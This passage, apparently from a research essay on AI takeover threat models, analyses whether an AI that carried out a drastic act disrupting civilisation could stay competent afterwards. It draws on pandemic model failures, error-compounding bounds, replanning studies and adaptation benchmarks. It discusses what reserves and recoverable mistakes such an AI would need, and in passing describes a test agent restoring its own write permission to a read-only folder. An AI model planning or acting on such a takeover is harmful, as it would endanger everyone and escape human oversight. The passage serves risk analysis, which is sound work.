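The AI's models give wrong answers about things the collapse has altered, such as prices and behaviour. When the collapse removes a data feed, the AI has no current information, even if its model is still right. Losing the feed is arguably worse, because the AI would also use those reports to discover that its other models are wrong.

A collapse might reduce the AI's competence less than this suggests. It would remove some of the problems that make freight hard, such as congestion, customs checks and narrow delivery slots. The AI might also no longer need a national freight network. If its aim requires only that ten lorries supply two data centres, it can do without most of the old customers and their habits. Premise 2 is therefore fairly secure for running the old economy, but much less so for a small project that needs few people. The extent of the damage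 matters too, since a drastic act disables large parts of civilisation but not necessarily all of it.

### The pandemic as a natural experiment

In 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic changed how people shopped, travelled and used electricity within weeks, while thousands of companies had prediction models in use. This makes it a useful example of sudden change, but the models were narrow. Each was built for one kind of prediction, and most could not take news reports as input.

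Some predictive models got much worse during the COVID-19 pandemic. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, had a model that predicted whether a shop would have an item in stock. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March 2020, according to Vanian's *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). In *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (2021), an airline's model of which passengers would buy extras scored 75% in training and 50% in testing. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* describes an algorithm for finding the sickest cancer patients that became 30% less likely to identify a patient correctly.

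Electricity forecasts offer the most detailed record. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) found that the average error of a standard model rose from 1.39% to 4.83% in the first month of lockdown. An error of that size matters because grid operators have to match supply to demand closely, and experts had to step in to correct the forecasts. *Impact of COVID-19 lockdown in short-term load forecasting* (López, Valero and Senabre, 2025) reports a significant loss of precision in Spain as well.

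How well fraud detection held up in the pandemic is more disputed. Chartis Research's *Fraud-busting in the new 'normal'* says detection systems were producing "dramatically more false positives", but gives no figures. Nuno Sebastião, chief executive of the fraud-software company Feedzai, said his clients' models handled lockdown fairly easily and alert rates stayed flat, though he was selling the software. *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (2023) compared methods on card payments from 2018 and 2020. The best, LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, lost a lot of its accuracy but still beat most of its rivals on most of the 2020 data. After a collapse, an AI might likewise lose much of its competence and still be more competent than anyone else.

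The failures were also far from universal. In August 2020, about 35% of UK banks surveyed for *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reported that their machine learning models had performed worse, though the survey did not measure by how much.

Recovery usually took weeks or months. Instacart's measure was back to about 85% by 9 June. Its engineers had retrained the model on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks, accepting a smaller sample to get a more recent one. In France, the error of the best single adaptive model that Obst and colleagues tested fell from 2.73% in the first month to 1.62% over the following seven weeks. But at American Express, a new fraud model that should have taken about three months to build and roll out took nearly a year, according to Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live.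 Then Covid Hit* (2021).

People did this work. At American Express, staff in India and the United States worked around the clock and wrote manual overrides for purchases that the old model would have flagged. Even the adaptive French model needed researchers to specify when the lockdown had begun. A capable AI could probably do much of the engineering itself, so the need for human engineers in these cases is weaker evidence about such a system than the drop in accuracy is.

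The supply of fresh data is harder to replace. Instacart says its models adapt slowly to abrupt shifts because they need many observations, and that reports from its human shoppers on which items they had found were very useful for prediction. Those shoppers kept working during the pandemic. American Express still had its cloud provider, although scarce capacity meant that testing one new idea took up to a month. Since the pandemic removed very little, despite changing a great deal, a collapse would probably cause larger errors and be harder to recover from.

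### Reading about disasters

One objection is that today's models, unlike a grocery company's stock predictor, have been trained on accounts of disasters, so a collapse is rare in their data but not absent. A freight AI built on such a model would have learned that people hoard fuel and that money can become worthless. In terms of the bound, its training already gives it some information about the right answers when the banks are closed, which records of the working world could not have provided.

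This is a good reply to the simplest version of premise 2, in which the AI keeps acting as though firms that have collapsed still exist. It is less convincing about quantities. The AI may learn from a history of a famine that farmers hide grain, but not how much a particular village is hiding or what the villagers would accept in exchange. Most accounts also describe disasters in which aid and trade eventually arrived from a functioning world outside.

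There seems to be no direct test of how much such reading helps, but the French electricity study tested something similar on a small scale. Italy locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues adjusted one French model using only what had happened in Italy. On the first two days of the French lockdown, its typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the standard model. From mid-April, though, its error was 6.09%, about twice the standard model's 3.12%, because Italian demand had recovered faster than French demand. A version that started from the Italian experience and then kept learning from French data had an error of 1.72%, but it needed new French demand data every half hour.

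## How prediction errors grow over a long plan

Premise 3 is that the system's predictions and plans fail badly in the changed world. The adaptive French electricity model could correct itself during lockdown because it received new demand figures every half hour. An AI that plans months ahead has to base forecasts on earlier forecasts that it can't yet check. Its errors can compound, so a plan can fail even when each individual prediction is nearly right.

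### A bound on the error

Suppose an AI forecasts a depot's fuel stock, as a share of the depot's capacity, one day at a time, and uses each day's forecast to make the next. Let $e$ be the largest error its model makes in one day when it starts from the true stock. Let $L$ be the model's sensitivity, meaning that if two starting stocks differ by some amount, the next day's forecasts differ by at most $L$ times that amount.

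After one day the error is at most $e$. On the second day the model starts from a figure that may be wrong by $e$, which contributes up to $Le$, and it adds a new error of up to $e$. On the third day the total is at most $L^2e + Le + e$. After $H$ days, the error is at most

$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

If $L = 1$, the sum is $eH$. With $e = 0.01$, or 1% of the depot's capacity, the bound is as follows.

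| Days ahead | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.093 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

The possible error after 25 days is nearly the whole depot when $L = 1.1$, but it never exceeds $e/(1-L) = 0.1$, or a tenth of the depot, when $L = 0.9$. A better model helps little when $L$ is above 1. If the AI cuts its daily error from 0.01 to 0.001, the time before the possible error reaches the whole depot only rises from about 25 days to about 48.

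Whether $L$ is above or below 1 depends on whether a shortage grows or shrinks. In a working economy, when a depot has less fuel than expected, it orders more, and if each day's deliveries close a tenth of the gap, $L$ is 0.9. After a collapse, drivers who see the stock running low may rush to fill their tanks. If that widens the gap by a tenth each day, $L$ is 1.1. Much of civilisation damps errors, because warehouses hold spare stock, prices rise when goods run short, and staff notice and fix wrong orders. Panics and epidemics amplify small differences instead.

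A drastic act would remove many of the dampers. I think removing them supports premise 3 better than the loss of accuracy at each step, because a tenfold rise in $e$ multiplies the bound by ten, while raising $L$ from 0.9 to 1.1 multiplies it by more than a hundred over 50 days. The AI could avoid some of this growth in error by relying on dampers that remain, such as a large fuel tank of its own.

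The bound is a worst case, though, in which every day's error is as large as possible and points the same way. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel. With $L = 1$, fifty such errors of typical size 0.01 usually add up to about 0.07, compared with the worst case of 0.50.

A large $L$ is a warning that errors could explode, but it is poor evidence that they will, because the bound can be very loose. Song and Cai (2026) illustrate this in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*. They derive the bound for models of networks, whose nodes might stand for tools, skills or tasks, and split $L$ into a factor for the network's shape and a factor for the model. They then simulated seven kinds of network with 50 nodes each. A simple chain had an estimated amplification factor of 8.7, which would allow errors to grow by thirty orders of magnitude over 32 steps, but the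 typical squared error at step 32 was 0.0005, almost unchanged since step 4. A network in which every node is connected to every other had a factor of 225 and an even smaller error. Errors in some predictions did grow out of control, but this happened most often on networks with a few highly connected hubs, whose factor was only about 24.

### How fast errors grow in text worlds

Language models can also serve as world models by describing in words what an action will lead to. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of such a model on the same data from three text environments, including a simulated company called CEO-Bench. A recursive version predicted one step at a time and fed each prediction into the next. A direct version took the whole list of planned actions and predicted the final result without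 intermediate steps. The team's own method also took the whole list at once, but wrote down what each action would change. For CEO-Bench, the team scored each forecast out of 100 for how well it matched the company's cash, subscribers, business customers and open problems.

| | 1 step ahead | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 92.5 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| Direct | 89.0 | 82.7 | 74.8 |
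| Single pass with each change listed | 93.8 | 88.1 | 81.7 |
| Assuming that nothing changes | 90.1 | 74.6 | 59.2 |

The recursive version predicted better than the direct one at short range and worse at ten steps, as one would expect if errors compound. But its accuracy declined gradually, and even at ten steps it did much better than a forecast of no change.

Wang and colleagues also inserted a false fact, a loss of $5,000 a week, into the models' description of the company. This lowered a recursive version's score by 8 points at one step and 12 at ten, and never by more than 14. The false belief persisted but its effect did not compound, which roughly matches the bound for a single early mistake when $L$ is close to 1. Their own method lost only 1.7 points on average. Part of compounding error therefore comes from how the system makes its forecasts, and a capable AI could reduce it by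 forecasting differently.

A planner also needs a model whose forecasts change with the plan. The team tested this by following the same history with a growth, cost-cutting or control strategy. Only their own method's forecasts reliably tracked the strategy supplied. Forecasts from the plain recursive and direct versions did not, despite respectable average scores.

All of these tests took place in the environments that had supplied the training data, so they measure how errors grow in familiar conditions. After a collapse, the error at each step would be larger from the start. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that the most important events in physical systems, such as rare faults, may never appear in a fixed set of training data. Compounding error is a problem even without such events, and *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan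 and colleagues (2026), lists it among the field's persistent challenges.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar places

An agent's mistakes can also lead it into situations where it makes more mistakes. The roboticists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this in 2010 for imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert.

Suppose the learner chooses wrongly with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert visits, and that a task has $T$ steps. At each step there is a chance of about $\epsilon$ that the learner makes its first mistake. The mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went. It has no examples to copy there, so in the worst case it goes on choosing wrongly for all the remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$. Adding this up over $T$ steps gives an expected extra cost of at most

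$$T \times \epsilon \times T = \epsilon T^2$$

Doubling the length of a task quadruples the maximum number of extra mistakes. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, a task of 100 steps can involve up to 10 extra mistakes and a task of 200 steps up to 40.

In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts on its own, an expert states what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the learner trains on these corrections together with the old examples. After several rounds it has seen how to recover from its own typical mistakes. If each mistake, including the recovery from it, adds at most $u$ to the total number of extra mistakes, the main part of that total is now $u\epsilon T$, which grows only in proportion to the task's length. With $u = 5$, the 100-step task involves half an extra mistake on average and the 200-step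 task involves one.

Both parts of the remedy would be hard for an AI to get. It cannot visit the aftermath before the drastic act, and afterwards it has no expert to consult, though it may not need one if, unlike an imitator, it can work out the right action from the results. The formula also depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong decision can spoil everything that follows, $u$ is about as large as $T$, and the total loss again grows with the square of the plan's length.

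### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A planner uses a model to predict the result of each possible plan, then picks the plan with the best predicted result. A plan can look best because it is good or because the model overestimates it. The search therefore tends to favour plans that the model overestimates, which is known as model exploitation.

For example, suppose an AI compares 1,000 plans that are all in fact worth nothing, and its estimates of their worth have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 3.2. If the AI had compared only ten plans, the highest would have been about 1.5. The more plans an AI compares, the more it tends to overestimate the one it chooses. In the aftermath, a freight AI whose model wrongly assumed that abandoned lorries still had full tanks would tend to choose plans that depended on those lorries. An AI could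 also choose a drastic act because its model overrates the aftermath.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and rewards and cannot test actions itself. An AI considering a drastic act is in much the same position. The usual precautions are to penalise actions that the record doesn't cover and to predict only a few steps ahead.

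In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) dropped both precautions. They trained 100 world models on the same record of a simulated robot and let the agent practise in them. An imagined run stopped when the models disagreed more than they ever did about the recorded data. Runs routinely lasted 64 to 512 steps. Without a change to the models' internal design, the predicted states in one test ran out of control after about ten steps.

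They also found that cutting the runs short avoided compounding error but could make exploitation worse. When they made the stopping rule stricter, the average score on twelve walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. At the end of a short run, the agent has to rely on a learned guess about the value of everything that comes later, and that guess was far too optimistic.

This counts against the idea that long forecasts are inherently useless. The method roughly matched the best cautious methods on the walking and running tasks, scoring 80.1 against 83.6, but scored only 28.8 against 64.9 in mazes. It also generally did worse where the record covered only a narrow range of behaviour. A record of the working world covers almost none of the aftermath. The same stopping rule, if it worked properly there, would probably halt most imagined runs almost immediately, so the AI would avoid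 trusting bad forecasts but would still lack good ones.

Ni and colleagues illustrate this choice with a small example. An agent has a record of one slot machine, which pays half the time, and no record of a second. If it penalises unfamiliar options heavily enough, it never tries the second machine. Without the penalty, it tries the second machine briefly and then keeps playing whichever pays more. It loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better, so exploration is sensible as long as a bad try does little harm.

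### Long tasks for language-model agents

Most AI agents now in use, meaning systems that carry out tasks over many steps, are language models. The evidence about them covers how often they finish long tasks, not how far their predictions drift.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means an amount of work that takes a person a minute. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

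$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is its half-life, the length of task that it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. High reliability is expensive on this model. The agent succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. An agent with a half-life of one working month, or 160 hours, would be 99% reliable only up to about 2.3 hours.

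Ord fitted the model to results from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, on 170 software and reasoning tasks. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a half-life of 59 minutes, meaning it succeeded half the time on tasks of that length. It succeeded 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, while the model predicts that rate at 19 minutes. People's success rate fell more slowly than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at twelve hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time at that length, possibly because they were better at correcting earlier mistakes.

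Ord has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task proceeds. If so, an agent would be more likely to complete a long project than the half-life suggests. But Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve of success against task length cannot establish such a decline. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half are easier, with a half-life of ten hours. About 28% of tasks that take an hour fail. Between task lengths of nine and ten hours, the success rate falls by only about 7% of its value, because nearly all the successes at that length are on easier tasks. The risk of failure therefore seems to decline, although it is constant within each task.

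Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through 100 chains of arithmetic eight times each. When the chain had 24 steps, it got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in 573. A second model's accuracy fell even more. Most of the first model's drop seemed to come from having to keep track of longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

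An agent's past mistakes can also make new ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best model tested without written reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then altered the record of earlier answers to vary the share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were no less vulnerable.

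This kind of compounding is worse than usual because $e$ itself increases as errors accumulate. But Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason in writing before they answer. These models could also do far more steps in one go, and GPT-5 did over 2,100. We should not expect a system capable of a drastic act to have this weakness, since reasoning models had already lost it in 2025.

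Existing tests have also become too easy to show the limits of the latest models. METR (2026) reports that even its enlarged set contains relatively few tasks that these models cannot do. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* has the same difficulty with a narrower measure, the length of task that a model can do without writing out any reasoning. It estimates that this length is probably 15 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Using data up to April 2026, the same forecasters had expected models to reach about 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

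All these tasks take place in a working world, and most have a clear right answer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which supplied Ord's data, found that newer agents were much better than older ones at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it. They still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information. These were early agents, but both conditions would be extreme in the aftermath.

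### Replanning

The main reply to premise 3 is that a sensible system would act for a few steps, observe the result and plan again from what it saw, rather than follow a long forecast blindly. Each observation replaces what the system had predicted with what actually happened, so errors can grow for only a few steps.

In the depot example with $L = 1.1$, the bound after 50 days was 11.6. If the AI checks the stock every five days, its forecast is never wrong by more than about 0.06. Frequent checks can even make up for a very poor model. Suppose the collapse makes the AI's model ten times worse, raising $e$ to 0.1. With a check every day, the forecast is still never wrong by more than 0.1, which is better than the old model's bound of 0.16 after ten days without a check.

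Some robotics results seem to contradict this. Many robots that learn from human demonstrations do better if they carry out several actions before looking again. The usual explanation is that errors compound less when the robot makes fewer decisions. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on a simulated furniture-assembly task and found that it accounts for only part of the effect.

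The robots usually saw only the last two camera frames, while the people they copied remembered what they had been doing. A robot that replanned after every action could therefore lose track of its progress. In the furniture task, it would repeatedly line up a table leg without ever inserting it. The researchers also replaced the human demonstrator with a program that used only what the robot could see. Replanning after every action, or nearly every action, then worked best on the furniture task and three other simulated tasks. Giving the robot a longer memory had a similar effect, including on two real tasks. With 1,000 demonstrations of the furniture task, the best long-memory robots replanned after fewer than four actions and succeeded 93.2% of the time. The best short-memory robot replanned after six and succeeded 90.6% of the time.

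Zeng and colleagues also tried to reduce compounding error directly, again on the furniture task. Three rounds of a variant of DAgger, each with 40 corrections, hardly changed how often it was best to replan. Compounding error mattered when the robot learned from only 100 demonstrations, but had little influence with 200 or more. An AI in the aftermath would start with very little relevant data, so the result with 100 demonstrations may apply to it more than the main result does.

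Replanning also requires new observations. If the depot's fuel gauge no longer reports and the roads are closed, the AI cannot check the stock, and its forecast keeps drifting. Even when the AI can check, this only corrects its estimate of how much fuel there is. It will make a similar error the next day unless it also updates the world model that produced the wrong forecast. Frequent checks make such errors tolerable for fuel, but they help less when a decision takes months to show its effects, as when the AI must choose in spring which spare parts to make for the winter.

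### One long bet, followed by many small ones

An AI can test many of its predictions and change its mind before a drastic act, but replanning afterwards cannot restore civilisation. The decision to act therefore depends largely on a single forecast that reaches months into a world the AI has never observed. Compounding error and model exploitation are both good reasons to think that this forecast could be wrong.

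The aftermath is different because most decisions there are small and can be corrected. If the AI expects a pump to be delivered on Tuesday and no lorry arrives, it knows by Wednesday and can try something else. Its forecasts may be wrong every day and it can still get by. Premise 3 is therefore weak as a claim about day-to-day operation, unless the AI is also cut off from information.

The premise is stronger where a mistake is irreversible. If an AI ruins its only set of chips by letting them overheat, it cannot learn from the mistake and try again. Suppose it makes 1,000 important decisions in the first year, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the project. Its chance of getting through the year is about 37%. If the risk per decision is 1 in 10,000, its chance is about 90%. This applies Ord's constant-hazard model again, but only to mistakes that the AI cannot repair,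 which may be a small fraction of those it makes.

Reserves strongly affect how many mistakes are irreversible. If a site has only one cooling pump, a wrong estimate of when a replacement will arrive can destroy the site, but if it has twenty spares, the same error delays work by an afternoon. A long forecast also doesn't have to be right in detail. An AI could be wrong about prices, survivors and roads and still be right that enough of its computing capacity would last. But reserves only help if they include whatever runs out, and the AI would have to choose most of them before disrupting civilisation, using its least reliable forecast.

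## Coping with unfamiliar conditions without retraining

Premise 4 is that the system cannot relearn before its failure is beyond repair. A system can relearn by changing its model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, but that usually takes a lot of new data. A faster way is to leave the weights alone and reason from what happens, as a hotel guest does with an unfamiliar shower. If a system can cope like this, $T_L$ might be hours instead of months.

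Suppose the freight AI's lorries keep coming back from a depot without fuel. The AI has to notice that something has changed, diagnose the cause and revise its plan. It needs another depot if this one is empty, but a different driver if the guards are turning away people they don't know. An AI that notices the problem but misdiagnoses it may keep sending lorries to an empty depot, or keep sending drivers the guards won't admit.

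### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to Chollet's puzzles, tests whether a system can learn how an unfamiliar environment works. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games, 110 of which the foundation keeps private so that developers can't train on them. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last move. Nobody tells it the rules or how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers, cultural symbols and similarities to existing games, so a player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

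The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed every level on their first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten testers solved each one, and a typical person might well fail several.

The score measures how few actions a player needs. If an AI completes a level in $a$ actions, and the median person among those who completed it needed $h$, the AI's score for that level is

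$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 1. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions. An AI that finished every level with 26% more actions than the median person would score about 63%, so a middling score need not mean that it failed to solve the games.

A very low score means that the AI completed few levels. The testers stop an AI once it has used five times the human number of actions, so it scores at least 4% on any level it completes. In a game with five levels, the first level counts for a fifteenth of the game's score. An AI that completed only the first level of every game, as slowly as the testers allow, would get about 0.3%. In March 2026, the four leading models that the foundation tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

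ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two models that still scored below 0.5% on the benchmark that May. The models usually noticed what their actions did. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw within six moves that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container before dipping it to copy a pattern. In another, it completed the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, kept using that theory in the second level and never recovered. Both models also kept mistaking the games for familiar ones such as Tetris. An AI would be making much the same mistake if it disrupted civilisation and then treated the survivors as ordinary customers.

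These failures would be good evidence for premise 4 if they had lasted. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own memory features. In a run with those features and the highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That median excludes everyone who failed the level, which makes it harder to beat, but Astra could keep notes and the people had no notepad.

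Astra invented a compact notation for those notes. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists in order the changes to two mechanisms, identified by their colour numbers. In a separate test where it could also run code, Astra wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra built and corrected a world model of a place it had never seen without any change to its weights.

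### What the model remembers between moves

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information the model can retain. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed older material when the record became too long.

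OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which tested the older GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting retained the model's reasoning, and the other condensed old material. The Decoder explained that the official harness had been discarding the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs the same set-up for every provider. It now publishes both kinds of score.

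Later models show the same pattern. The figures below combine ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard scores that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December.

| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

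(ARC Prize's list doesn't name the harness behind Fable's 97.7%, but it was presumably the one with Anthropic's memory features.)

Memory made more difference to Astra than deliberation. It scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even with its reasoning setting off, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on that setting. An AI running its own affairs would hardly choose to discard its own reasoning, so the higher figures are probably the better guide to how it would cope, as long as the machines that store its records keep working.

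An AI might not need many machines to adapt without retraining. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor with no internet connection. It tested guesses about each game in short bursts of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files it could reread later. The agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of a competition for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder designed it for these benchmarks, so it is weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's result. Still, a system cut off from the network and most of its hardware could apparently keep much of its ability to learn this way.

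The ability is also recent and uneven. On ARC Prize's list, Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 6% in October, although both are capable in other respects.

### When a working plan stops working

Unlike a player of ARC-AGI-3, who knows from the start that the rules are unknown, the freight AI begins the aftermath with rules that have worked for years and has to find out which of them have failed. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies this second situation using agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer.

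A system called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) starts from a task that a model, GPT-5.5, has completed successfully, and looks for conditions the model relied on. For instance, the model may have saved its result in a certain folder, assuming it could write there. AGNI then makes the folder read-only without warning the agent, and leaves the instructions and the test for success unchanged. The agent might restore its write permission and carry on.

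Changes can affect what the agent observes, which actions are available or permitted, or how the computer responds. AGNI keeps a change only if the original solution fails and a revised one succeeds. GPT-5.5 must also complete the changed task at least once, and its successful runs must show that it ran into the change and adapted.

The difference between an agent's success rates on the original and changed tasks is its adaptation gap. These are the results for five of the seven models on one set of 140 pairs of tasks:

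| | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |

On a set based on Terminal-Bench 2, a harder collection of tasks, GPT-5.5's score fell only from 88.8% to 79.7%. Every model's score fell on every set. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 before the changes and much worse after them, which supports the earlier point that present skill is poor evidence of how quickly a system can relearn.

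AGNI discards every change that leaves the old solution working, so these gaps measure the loss from changes that break the plan, not from typical changes. Many things could change in the aftermath without affecting a given plan at all. But AGNI also discards changes that GPT-5.5 never overcame, so the hardest cases are missing, which makes the results look better than they should, especially for GPT-5.5.

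Most of the difference between models that adapted well and those that adapted badly arose after they had noticed the change. Singh and colleagues used a judge based on GPT-5.5 to label each step of each run, including GPT-5.5's own. By these labels, GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the change in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 diagnosed it in 55.3% and revised its strategy in 47.1%. Models that adapted less well more often repeated an approach that had already failed, and they gave up sooner.

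When the researchers used the instructions to describe the exact change, without advice on what to do about it, the models recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average. An AI that had carried out a drastic act would be in a partly similar position, because it would know what it had done. But it might not foresee all the effects, such as depot guards keeping the fuel for their families because the AI had shut down the banks and they were no longer getting paid.

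Training that includes changed tasks can narrow the adaptation gap. The researchers first trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 ordinary tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the changed ones, so the gap grew. They then trained a second copy on 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of the same 4,000, and it reached 59.8% on the original tasks and 29.5% on the changed ones. When they also had the model state the purpose of each action during training, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, it reached 64.3% on the original tasks and 37.9% on the changed ones.

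This weakens premise 4, because it suggests a system can practise adapting in general without practising for the particular changes it will meet. It is less clear how far the practice carries over, because on tasks from a different collection, training on changed versions raised success after a change only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

### Rules that drift unannounced

An error message tells an agent that a folder is read-only. Other changes only make the results somewhat worse, which an agent may attribute to bad luck. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on these less obvious changes.

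In each of the benchmark's 256 episodes, the agent gets a job in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. For each case in a series, it sees several readings and chooses one of four actions that range from mild to drastic. A hidden rule determines which action is best. Some readings count towards a stronger action, some count against it and others are irrelevant. Before each batch of cases, the agent can invent trial cases and see how well every action would have done. Partway through, without the agent being told, one of the readings that mattered is replaced by another, and a further reading starts to count in the opposite direction.

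Random choices would score 0 on average, and choosing the best action every time would score 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 67.25. GPT-6 Sol, from the same family as Astra, scored 61.9, and no other model reached 55. Six of the models had learned enough for the change to hurt them, and they lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it. By the end of an episode, they had recovered only partly and were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their scores before the change.

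Here the agents often failed at the first step. The researchers asked them which readings mattered, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. The two answers were identical in 36.3% of the relevant episodes. Agents found it easier to notice that a new reading mattered than that an old one had reversed direction. In 17.7% of episodes they caught both readings in the replacement but missed the reversal, while in only 4.1% they caught the reversal but missed the replacement.

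Familiar patterns could often reverse in the aftermath. In a working economy, for example, offering a higher price makes a delivery more likely. Once there are no police, people may mainly take such an offer as a sign that the buyer is worth robbing. An AI with long experience of prices would have to stop trusting a signal that had nearly always been reliable.

Wang and colleagues varied the set-up to find out what held the agents back. Removing the rule change raised scores by 6.2 points on average, though GPT-6 Sol barely improved. Letting agents keep the record of earlier cases, which the benchmark normally deletes, raised scores by 9.4 points. As in ARC-AGI-3, some of the apparent failure to adapt comes from testing a model without its memory. But one model did worse with the record. It ran far fewer trials of its own and probably relied on cases that the new rule had made misleading.

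Making agents run more trials didn't help. The average number of different trial cases rose from 34 to 54, but scores fell by 2 points. The agents probably chose uninformative trials. If the freight AI is trying to find out why its lorries return empty, it will learn very little by sending ten more of the same lorries with the same drivers. Sending one local driver would help it work out whether the depot is empty or the guards are suspicious.

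### Why the results differ

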